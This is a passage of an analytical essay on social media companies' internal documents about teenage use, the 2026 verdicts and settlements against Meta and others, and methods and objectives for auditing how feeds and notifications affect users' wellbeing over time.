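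In January 2017, a Snap employee joked about a "mass psychosis" in which 17 million people had to keep their streaks going. The employee was also glad that the team's work would make streaks even more fun. Staff had noticed the pressure to maintain streaks and were strengthening the feature anyway, though the joke is not a clinical diagnosis.

### How much concerns mood or relapse

The Tech Oversight Project's list describes 36 internal documents from Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok. At least 13 are about winning or keeping young users, and nine deal with heavy, compulsive or late-night use. Only two mention notifications that draw people in. One is a plan for "School Blasts", mass notifications during the school day, and the other is a review of outside research. These counts are a rough check on news coverage, which gives the impression that the leaked and unsealed files are mostly about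 total use and notifications, with much less about mood or relapse.

Users' wellbeing comes up more often than notifications, usually because researchers had asked about it. But none of the group's descriptions mentions a plan to lower anyone's mood, time ads to users' moods, or bring back people who had quit.

This is weak evidence that such plans didn't exist. The group chose documents for a report on teenagers and schools, and many of the documents are heavily redacted. The plaintiffs may also never have asked for the relevant records, as with the selfie claim.

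| Material | Nearest pattern | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's body image surveys | Mood-shifting | Do girls who feel worse then use Instagram more? |
| Project Mercury | Mood-shifting | Did the ranking lower people's mood, or Facebook as a whole? |
| Béjar's survey | Mood-shifting | Did the recommender choose the posts that made people feel worse? |
| TikTok's 260 videos | Pacing | Does watching create the habit, or do keen users watch more? |
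| TikTok's time prompts | Pacing | How many of those who carried on had wanted to stop? |
| TikTok's 2021 strategy document | Pacing | How did staff measure compulsive use? |
| The "pushers" chat | Pacing | Had anyone measured a loss of enjoyment? |
| "School Blasts" | Timing | Were students easier to influence in class, or just easier to reach? |
| YouTube's autoplay slides | Timing | Do people sleep more with autoplay off? |
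| "Creatures of Habit" and the "hooked" quotation | Re-entry | What brought teenagers back, the feed or their friends? |
| Meta's 2018 retention report | Re-entry | Had any of the users who stayed tried to leave? |
| Snap's streaks email | Re-entry | Do streaks bring back people who want to quit? |

Most of the matches are loose. The documents about mood shifting all concern whether use makes people feel worse, and none reports whether feeling worse leads to more use.

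In a Facebook document from February 2018 that may be relevant, staff noted that Facebook use was correlated with lower wellbeing, but that the effect reversed longitudinally, presumably meaning when they followed the same people over time. Perhaps people who already felt low used Facebook more, but the list's one-line description doesn't give enough detail to tell. A reader who saw only the first half of the finding would take it as evidence of harm.

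### The companies' defense

Meta told Katzenberger that the accusations rest on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". It has a point about the quotes, because most of the documents cited in the 5,807-page filing that Katzenberger covered were missing or incomplete, and many appeared only as snippets.

Safety research also makes the companies that do it look worse than those that don't, because it produces memos about harm. If courts and journalists treat every such memo as an admission of wrongdoing, companies will have a reason to stop the research, much as the betting rulings discourage operators from finding out which customers are in trouble.

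Some memo writers also have strong views. Jurors in a Tennessee trial heard that a senior Meta researcher had called the states' accusations "somewhat hard to refute". He testified that he was an internal critic of the company's legal and communications strategy (MLex, 2026).

The surviving documents may also understate a problem. According to another MLex report (2026), the Oakland jury saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting important information on teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Companies also choose which findings to quote. The plaintiffs say Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use in 3.1% of Facebook users and "mild" problems in another 55%, but The Markup reports that the published research mentioned only the 3.1%, as an upper bound. Whether that was misleading depends on what counted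 as mild. Meta could settle many such disputes by publishing the full documents, as it did with the two Instagram decks in 2021.

The companies are right that the outside evidence is mixed. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) offers seven lines of evidence that the damage is large enough to show up across whole populations. The experiments on feed ranking found little or no average effect on wellbeing, and the deactivation trials found small gains, but most of the participants were adults.

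### What the verdicts settled

The New Mexico jury reached its verdict on March 24, 2026, and the Los Angeles jury reached its verdict the next day, according to Common Dreams' *‘Earthquake for Big Tech’* (2026). *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the New Mexico jury set the $375 million penalty and that further orders had raised the total to $942 million by August.

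The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she got hooked on social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). In June, the judge rejected requests for a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said it would appeal too.

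The Los Angeles verdict is a narrow finding about cause. Under California law, a substantial factor in causing harm must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause, and jurors in a civil case only have to find it more likely than not. They heard about one person's life and a combination of design features, including infinite scroll and autoplay. They did not estimate how much any single feature contributed or how it affects other users.

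The K.G.M. verdict is compatible with the experiments that found no average effect, because a platform could badly harm one girl while helping others. A platform could also do serious harm across its users and still probably not be the cause of a particular user's depression. If it raised the share of its users with depression from 10% to 15%, it would have caused a third of the cases, so it would probably not be the cause for a depressed user picked at random.

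A finding of deception depends on what a company knew and what it told the public. Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico accused Meta of failing to disclose the dangers of addiction and child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and that Meta's lawyers replied that it does disclose risks. Whether a company misled people about a risk is a separate question from how much harm its product does. Internal surveys are strong evidence in a deception case, even if they can't show causation, because they show what staff had told their managers.

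In August, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion to settle with the states, subject to court approval, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The Oakland trial ended without a ruling on the documents.

The next trial in Los Angeles, of claims by two teenagers against Meta and Snap, also ended in settlements. AFP's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reports that jury selection began on October 28. Meta's settlement with one of the plaintiffs was announced two days later, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap settled on November 2, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube had already settled.

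These settlements are poor evidence for or against the companies. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defenses on causation but are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict. Sarah Gardner, a longtime critic of Snap, believes the company settled to keep thousands of internal documents from the public.

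## Measuring wellbeing over time and testing a live system

Under its settlement with the states, Meta agreed to default time limits and late-night restrictions for teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to determine independently whether such measures work. Usage logs can show that a girl has stopped opening Instagram at midnight, but not whether she is asleep or lying awake wondering what her friends are saying. To learn that, researchers have to ask her repeatedly how she feels.

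### Five ways to measure wellbeing

| Method | What it captures | Burden | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling: short questions at random moments | Momentary wellbeing and, with repetition, the wellbeing path | High, with several interruptions a day | People skip questions when they are busy or upset |
| Day reconstruction: people divide yesterday into episodes and rate how each one felt | Feelings during each activity, and how long it lasted | High, about an hour for a full day | People forget brief visits to an app |
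| Life-satisfaction scale: one or a few questions about life as a whole | Evaluative wellbeing | Very low | Small changes to a feed barely affect the answer |
| In-app survey: whether a post or session was worth the time, or whether the person regrets it | A judgment of one item or session | Low | It misses people who have left and most of the user's day |
| Inferred sentiment: software scores what people write | The tone of their posts | None | Tone can differ from feeling, and many people only read |

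Experience sampling tracks wellbeing over time most closely, because people report their feelings before they can forget or reinterpret them. Participants in the Twitter study by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues completed about 70% of their surveys. If people skip surveys mainly on bad evenings, the results will overstate their wellbeing. Questions placed inside a feed, as in one of the reranking trials, measure how people feel while scrolling but not in the hour after they stop.

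Day reconstruction lets researchers work out how much of the day a person spent in a bad mood. But someone who checked an app 30 times yesterday may remember only three of those checks. Showing participants their usage logs and asking about the times listed there would reduce this problem.

Life-satisfaction questions take seconds to answer, but the answers depend mostly on things like health, work and family. In-app surveys respond more to changes in the feed, but reported satisfaction can rise without any real improvement. Stray and colleagues' 2022 paper on human values points out that even controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied. Asking people the next morning whether they regret a session is a tougher test, because the pull of the app has worn off by then.

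Many notification tests use none of these methods. *Should I send this notification?*, a paper from Twitter, treats measures such as the open rate, and whether users could still receive notifications, as proxies for user experience. *TIM* (2024) describes a video service where engineers checked that no more people than usual were switching notifications off, but someone could feel worse after every notification for months without changing that setting.

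### Why a bad week can get a good rating

Surveys about the past week or month depend on memory. People tend to rate a past experience by its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end effect), while its length makes little difference to the rating (duration neglect).

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues demonstrated both in a 1993 experiment. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

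Now take two people who rate five days of their week out of 10. The first has a steady week of 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, which averages 6. The second has a week of 3, 4, 5, 8, 8, which averages 5.6. If each person's memory follows the mean of the peak and the end, the first week still scores 6, but the second scores 8. A survey at the end of the week would therefore favor the worse path by two points. (A plain average counts every day equally, which is itself a choice about how to add up welfare.)

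The cold-water trials lasted at most 90 seconds, and people may remember whole weeks differently, so the trials illustrate a possible error but don't predict its size. If a platform trained its ranker on end-of-week ratings, the ranker could learn to exploit this error by holding back the best content until the day of the survey. Surveying people on random days would remove the advantage of this timing, and collecting daily answers from some of them would show how much their memories differ from what they reported at the time.

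### People who leave and effects that cancel out

An in-app survey reaches only people who still use the app. Suppose 1,000 people who all rate their wellbeing at 6 out of 10 get a new feed. It raises the rating to 6.2 for 800 of them and lowers it to 3 for the other 200, who then quit. The in-app survey now shows an average of 6.2, but the average for everyone who got the feed has fallen to 5.56.

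Researchers should therefore text or email surveys to everyone they assigned to the feed, including those who have quit the app. They should continue for several months, because some of the 200 may recover after quitting. If all 200 return to 6 within a week, the feed did them much less harm than if they stay at 3.

Even a small difference in response rates between groups can distort the result. If an extra 5% of the treatment group fails to answer, and those people are one standard deviation worse off than the rest, the survey overstates the group's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations. That is as large as many of the effects researchers hope to detect. One remedy is to offer a larger payment to a random sample of the people who didn't answer, then check whether they differ from those who answered the first time.

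An average can also stay flat because gains and losses cancel out. If a feed raises half its users' wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the other half's by the same amount, the average effect is zero. The spread of wellbeing grows by only about 2% if the effect is unrelated to how people felt before. Detecting this would take about 20,000 people in each of the treatment and control groups, and it wouldn't show who was worse off. It is more useful to decide beforehand which users might react differently, such as people who are often lonely or want to cut down their use, and to measure the effect on each of these groups separately.

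### Designing the audit

An auditor who has a company's cooperation should start with one suspected pattern and write down what would count as evidence for it before seeing any results.

| Suspected pattern | What to randomize | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The hour of each notification | The learned schedule gains most when people feel low, and leaves them worse off |
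| Pacing | The gaps between a person's favorite kinds of content | Wider gaps prolong use and increase regret |
| Mood-shifting | The share of provoking content | Mood falls first, and use rises afterwards |
| Re-entry | Whether people who have quit get messages | Messages bring back people who wanted to stay away, and returning lowers their wellbeing |

If an auditor suspects that a video app sends notifications when people are having a bad evening, they can compare the app's learned schedule with random sending times. *TIM* reports a similar comparison, in which one group got notifications spread evenly over time and another got them at times a model chose. The same algorithm set the number of notifications for both groups, so the test isolated the effect of timing. Learned timing raised clicks by 1%, daily users by 0.1% and watch time by 0.066%.

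These gains are tiny on average. For someone who watches an hour a day, a 0.066% gain is 2.4 seconds a day, which can hardly affect anyone's wellbeing. But if the whole gain came from one user in a hundred, each would watch four extra minutes a day. The test would have to measure mood as well as clicks to show whether those people felt worse.

Randomizing each notification separately lets the auditor compare a person's good and bad evenings. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) describes this design. In its 30-day example, researchers repeatedly randomized two kinds of notification for each participant, with a 50% chance of sending each one, and recorded whether the person completed a survey or task that day. In the video-app audit, half the notifications would follow the learned schedule and half would go out at random times within the hours the user allows.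 The auditor would ask about mood shortly before some of the possible sending times, so the notification couldn't affect the answer.

A short test without randomization provides much weaker evidence. Rello (2016), in *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, asked 30 people to disable all notifications for a day and compared their answers with those from a baseline day. Such a comparison can reliably detect only an average change of about half the standard deviation of people's individual changes between the two days, or larger. The participants also knew what they had changed. Changes made at random times are less obvious to participants, but they should still agree beforehand to the surveys and the notification changes.

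### Hiding the clues to a bad evening

Random timing shows whether the learned schedule makes a difference. To find out how the system detects a bad evening, the auditor can train a second version of the model without time of day or recent behavior, such as the last hour's clicks and pauses, and use it for a separate, randomly chosen group of users. Blanking those inputs in the existing model would be a poor test, because the model was trained with them and might behave erratically without them.

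Removing inputs also makes predictions worse, so people may use the app less because its suggestions have become less relevant. A third group can control for this, with a model that keeps the time of day and recent behavior but leaves out something equally useful for prediction that has little to do with mood, such as what the person watched last year. If hiding the time of day and recent behavior reduces visits mainly on bad evenings, and hiding last year's viewing reduces them equally on all evenings, the system was probably using the time of day and recent behavior to identify bad evenings. A negative result is less conclusive, because other inputs, such as the phone's location, may carry some of the same information.

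### Keeping a group aside for a year

Each person in the randomized test gets a mixture of schedules, so the test can't show what months on one schedule would do. To measure that, the auditor needs a long-run holdout, a random group that stays off the learned schedule while everyone else gets it as usual. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) describes such a group at Twitter, to whom the company never sent algorithmically chosen push notifications. The outcome was minutes of use, but the same group could also have answered questions about wellbeing.

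*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Companies typically run experiments for three days to three months and use them to predict results over quarters or years. Most participants thought that an effect seldom changes direction over time. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time.

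However, the exceptions they identified include changes to content quality, which a wellbeing audit may examine. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, people spent less time on the platform at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. In another test, Facebook gave less weight to signals of quality, such as whether a post was clickbait, in the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, then gained watch time by the third month.

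Effects can also grow without changing direction. The workshop participants estimated that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining effect continues to halve each month, a two-week test captures less than 30% of the eventual effect and a three-month test about 88%.

All of these results concern engagement. Sigerson and colleagues explain why it is difficult for an auditor to save time by predicting a year's wellbeing from two weeks of mood, as companies predict retention from early clicks. Learning a reliable shortcut requires a large collection of long experiments, which few companies have. Shortcuts learned from ordinary usage data can get the direction of a long-term effect wrong, as they sometimes did in a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora.

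For the video app, the auditor could reasonably run a week of experience sampling before the test, then repeat it in the first, fourth, eighth and 26th weeks and at the end of the year. Adding a life-satisfaction question at the beginning and end would take little extra effort. The auditor should also record use on every device and in rival apps, since a person who watches less on this app may be watching more elsewhere.

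### How many people to include

To compare average wellbeing in two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the aim of detecting a real effect 80% of the time. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, n is about 6,300. If 30% of people drop out, the auditor has to recruit about 9,000 per group, although a larger sample doesn't correct the bias if unhappy people are more likely to leave. Measuring wellbeing before the test helps considerably. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required number roughly in half.

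The numbers change a great deal if the effect exists in only a tenth of users.

| Who is affected | Average effect in the sample | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.05 | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| A tenth of users, by 0.05 | 0.005 | 628,000 |
| The same tenth, if the auditor can recruit only them | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| The same tenth, if only half of the recruits belong to it | 0.025 | 25,100 |
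| A tenth of users, by 0.5 | 0.05 | 6,300 |

The last case is the easiest to misread. A loss of half a standard deviation is serious, but the report would show an average loss of 0.05, the same as if everyone had suffered a trivial loss. To tell the two apart, the auditor must have recorded in advance what might make someone vulnerable.

### Whether the gain comes from the people who lose

The auditor should also check whether the gain in engagement and the loss of wellbeing occur in the same people. It is tempting to pick out the users whose mood fell during the test and see whether they used the app more. But someone who loses a job may feel worse and watch more videos under any schedule. The auditor should instead divide people by what they reported before the test, then compare the learned schedule with random timing within each group. The results might look like this (the numbers are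 invented):

| Before the test | Share of users | Effect on daily use | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually in a good mood, happy with their use | 60% | +0.5 minutes | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Often low, happy with their use | 15% | +1 minute | 0 |
| Usually in a good mood, wants to cut down | 15% | +2 minutes | −0.03 |
| Often low, wants to cut down | 10% | +6 minutes | −0.12 |

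Under the learned schedule, 44% of the extra minutes watched come from the tenth of users who lose the most wellbeing. The average user watches 1.35 minutes more a day and loses less than 0.005 standard deviations of wellbeing, so the harm to this tenth is easy to miss in the overall figures. Detecting it would take about 1,100 of these users in each group, which means recruiting about 11,000 users per group. The auditor should choose which categories of users to compare before looking at the data, because with enough categories, some will appear harmed by chance.

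### When a test retrains the system

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) reports a field experiment that shows how a temporary change to a recommender can keep affecting people after it ends. The experiment tested a campaign to reduce late-night use on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which ran for about a week in spring 2022. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the ranker gave these clips a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. until it had shown the user one of them.

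The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls. About 18% of the treatment group saw a clip, compared with 2% of the controls. Across the whole treatment group, use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. For people who saw a clip only because of the higher score, the implied rise in night use was 93%. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

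Luo and colleagues argue that the ranker had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. When these users responded to the clips, the ranker learned from their responses and changed their feeds. Games, anime and sports, which tended to appear in the feeds of celebrity fans, took up a larger share of recommendations during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. Viewing of live streams, which the ranking change didn't cover, did not increase.

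The researchers didn't observe the retraining directly. Habit is another possible explanation, since a week of late nights could lead to more of them. But about a quarter of the rise in night use remained after eight weeks, and only about 4% would have remained if the habit had faded at the rate habits did in *Digital Addiction*. The change in content is more ambiguous because the ranker takes the time of day into account, so a person who starts watching at 2 a.m. may see more games and anime even without retraining. Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would help rule this out.

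Luo and colleagues report the largest shift towards celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, but none of the differences between groups of users is statistically significant. Their published margins of error for the campaign week were also calculated as if each person's days were independent. Correcting this would multiply the margins by at most 2.8. The increases in total and night use would still exceed them, but some of the smaller shifts between types of content might not.

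An audit can test the retraining explanation by adding a group that sees the clips but whose responses aren't used to train the ranker. If night use stays high only where the ranker can learn from responses, retraining is the likely cause. A ranker that learns from everyone may also apply what it learned from the treatment group to the ordinary control group, which Luo and colleagues think made their estimates too low. Training separate models for the two groups would prevent this.

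The platform counted the campaign as a wellbeing measure, but nobody surveyed the users. They may have enjoyed better-chosen videos, slept worse, or both. An auditor should therefore keep measuring both mood and use for at least two months after any temporary change, including changes made for the audit.

### What outsiders can do without the company

Independent researchers have lost some of their data sources. Boutopoulou notes that X ended its free research access in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024. Researchers can still get data from users or create their own accounts.

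With data donation, people download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. The records can include activity on phones and go back years, and researchers can match them with surveys. But a viewing history may omit what the person scrolled past, and donors may be unusually organized or worried about their use of the platform. The records also can't show how a person would have felt with a different feed.

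Browser extensions like the one Piccardi and colleagues used can supply that comparison, but they miss most phone use. With the user's permission, an Android app could hold notifications back and release them at random times. An outside team could use this to test the effects of timing without knowing anything about the platform's model.

Researchers could run 200 identical test accounts, stop using a random half, and record the messages each half gets. This would show how a platform treats people who leave. Logging back in to the unused accounts once would show whether the messages then change. But the method can't show whether the messages harm people, because it doesn't measure their effect on real users.

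### Data access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers another route. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and pay for independent audits (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Peers notes that ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit joined the regulated services in August 2026. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

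They must also offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Outside researchers can therefore run another experiment by paying a random half of their participants to switch to it, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's chronological feed. The switch can cover phones as well as computers.

The companies' risk assessments and audit reports are public. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free library that lets an AI assistant search them and cite the relevant pages. An outsider can start there to see which risks a company has acknowledged.

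Article 40 of the Act lets researchers who are independent of commercial interests request data that is already public on a platform. To request non-public data, they must also belong to a research organization, gain "vetted" status and publish their results free of charge. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they apply to a national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't.

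Researchers can request much of the data this audit needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) mentions each user's exposure and engagement history, the data behind personalized recommendations, ad targeting data, and A/B test results. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask for tighter security. It can also object that the data doesn't exist, which may often be true of wellbeing data.

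The process has been slow so far. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team's request concerning TikTok, filed on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected it in February 2026 because it fell short on five of seven points, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports from a September 2026 conference that regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data, and that the catalogs in which platforms list their available data were still superficial.

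Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them make a platform run an experiment. A team studying notification timing could ask for the results of tests like the one in *TIM*, broken down by hour and by how often people had used the app before. To learn about wellbeing, the team would have to recruit its own participants, survey them for several months, and, with their consent, request their notification and viewing histories.

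## Choosing an objective that counts welfare over time

If an audit finds that a feed makes some people worse off, engineers still need an objective other than engagement to train it on. Even a company that cared only about its users would find it hard to choose one, because it can see what people do but not what they get out of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a company.

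### When more use means less value

The user in this model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth 1 to the user if spent on something else.

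A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user gains nothing, but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items. Adding the parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a platform raises p and changes nothing else, with v at 3 and q at 0.8.

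| Moreishness | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from them. This holds for all values of v and q, as long as the content is worth seeing to begin with. Engagement on the platform climbs steadily until the user suddenly quits "cold turkey".

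Suppose the platform instead finds content that interests the reflective self for nine items and has no moreishness. Sessions are again nine items long, but the net value is 18 instead of 6, so session length alone can't distinguish the two cases. Engagement can also be a poor measure of welfare when there is no impulsive self. A series of repair videos may keep someone watching for an hour when one short video would have shown them how to fix the tap.

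Some moreishness can be good for the user, since gripping content is often better. If v rises from 3 to 4 as moreishness p rises from 0 to 1, net value peaks at a p of about 0.55, where sessions last 6 items. Engagement peaks at a p of about 0.94, where sessions last nearly 20 items and have no net value.

In the model, users know what a visit will be worth on average and stay away if that value is negative, so nobody expects to lose by visiting. This is too optimistic, because people in *Digital Addiction* used their apps more than they had predicted, and real users could well end up worse off for visiting. The model also assumes that users don't change from one session to the next. Because people's moods and habits do change, the objective has to value the whole course of their wellbeing.

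### Three ways to value a path

The simplest rule is to add up how good each moment feels. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, derive it from three assumptions:

- adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged
- making a moment better never lowers the total
- replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it

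Anyone who accepts all three must value a path by adding up the values of its moments, measured on a suitable scale. The order of the moments then makes no difference, and a bad evening next month counts as much as one tonight. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, however, usually discount the future. Kahneman and colleagues point out that discounting favors actions with immediate benefits and delayed harms, including many self-destructive ones.

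Kahneman and colleagues answer the objection that the last assumption is too strong by arguing that a person's rating of a moment already includes the effects of what came before it. In their example, someone tired from a morning of tennis will enjoy an afternoon walk less than someone who sat at a desk, and will rate it lower. In the same way, a person's rating of the fifth cat video already includes their boredom with the first four.

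When people answer a life-satisfaction question, they decide for themselves how to add up their welfare over time. Someone raising a small child may have worse moods than before and still reasonably judge that life is going better. Kahneman and colleagues don't deny this, since they apply their rule only where somebody has already judged that experience is what matters.

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) rejects summing momentary wellbeing for a different reason. If one life begins in hardship and ends in success, and another runs the other way with the same total, most people would call the improving life better. Velleman argues that this is because later events change what earlier ones meant. Ten unhappy years of marriage are wasted if they end in divorce, but may be the foundation of a better marriage if the couple work things out. He doesn't think that later years simply count for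 more. A politician offered ten successful years might not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would care whether they followed a long rise or came just before a collapse.

*A new well-being atomism (2022)* defends the opposite view, that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments. It uses a broad account of what makes a moment good, which may accommodate some of Velleman's examples.

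The dispute affects how to interpret a survey answer. Suppose one user rates five successive months 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, while another rates them 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Both totals are 25. If the first user looks back on the period more fondly than the second, the reason may be a memory error called the peak-end effect, in which people roughly average the best and last months, giving scores of 7 and 5. Or the first user may have decided, on reflection, that the period went well because it improved. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

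For a feed's effect over weeks, the sum of a user's welfare over time seems a sensible default, since an evening of videos rarely matters much to the story of someone's life. Years of compulsive use may be different. A person who struggles with an app and gets free of it has arguably done better than one who slid into heavy use, even if their total welfare is the same. An annual survey question about life as a whole could detect that difference, but it would be far too slow to train on.

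### Contentment that comes from getting used to things

People underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances, so they often predict their own happiness badly (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005). That is a good reason to measure feelings instead of relying on forecasts. But suppose a man used to see friends on Fridays and now spends those evenings on his phone. After a year, he rates his Fridays 6 out of 10, the same rating he used to give the evenings with friends. Whoever chooses the objective must decide whether that 6 should count in full, since the man may have adapted to seeing less of his friends.

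Suppose a user now spends Friday evenings on his phone instead of with friends and says he feels as good as before. If he really does, lowering his score means telling him he is wrong about his own feelings. But he may now give a 6 to an evening he would once have given a 5, and adding up ratings over time only works if the scale stays the same. He may also have forgotten what he is missing. Researchers could check by paying a random half of such users to spend several Fridays with friends, then asking both groups how they felt and how they want to spend the next one. If he prefers the phone after trying both, there is no good reason to discount his rating.

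His rating should then count in full as a measure of how he feels, but it isn't evidence that he agreed to the change. The company is badly placed to judge whether he did, because it profits from how he spends his Fridays. He can judge that better, particularly if someone asks him before the habit forms.

### Reading value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer value from when people come back. They assume that a moreish session tempts someone to return soon, while a worthwhile one keeps bringing them back for longer. For each user,

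visit rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

where s is the time since the session. The session leads directly to an average of a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through value, and b₁ and b₂ set how fast each effect fades, with b₁ larger. In most of their tests b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If a₁ and a₂ are equal, the impulse effect starts out four times as strong as the value effect, but one unit of time later it is only a fifth as strong.

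a₁ and a₂ depend on how well the content matches the user's impulsive and reflective tastes. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a recommender can learn both kinds of taste from enough data on visits. It then ranks items by the reflective tastes alone. On synthetic data, this gave users the highest value possible. Ranking by both tastes combined, as an engagement optimizer would, gave them close to half that value when the tastes conflicted even slightly.

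The method needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user, and somebody who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. Their proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is untrue of most feeds.

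A more basic problem is that the method can't tell impulse from value when b₁ and b₂ are equal, and its errors become very large. Habits make the two nearly equal because the effects of compulsive use can last for weeks, so the recommender could treat a relapse as a sign that the user values the platform. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction. They also warn against using daily active users as the target, since a platform could raise that number by making each session tempting enough to trigger another.

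### Separating temptation from enrichment

Ratings offer another clue, because people usually think harder when they rate something than when they choose it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment, meaning its real value to the user, and a temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

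A rating depends on the same mixture but with a larger λ. An item that people often choose and then rate poorly must therefore be high in temptation. The system estimates both qualities by fitting choices and ratings together.

Recommending the most enriching items doesn't work, because people ignore them. One of the paper's authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. The recommender instead aims to maximize the enrichment people actually get, including from what they do off the platform. In this invented example, λ is 0.25.

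| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Off the platform: scrolling elsewhere | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Off the platform: studying | 8 | 4 | 5 |

If the user would otherwise scroll elsewhere, the system should recommend only the science show. The user would scroll rather than watch the documentary, and adding cat videos to the list would cut the user's enrichment from 6 to 3. If the user would otherwise study, the science show does harm because it draws them away from studying. The system should then recommend either the documentary, which the user will ignore, or nothing.

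In simulations with 1,000 users, this approach beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation. It also did best in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the choices and assumed that temptation has no effect on the ratings. They then fitted their model to these data and tested the recommender on users simulated with the fitted model, so the result shows that the method works if the model is right.

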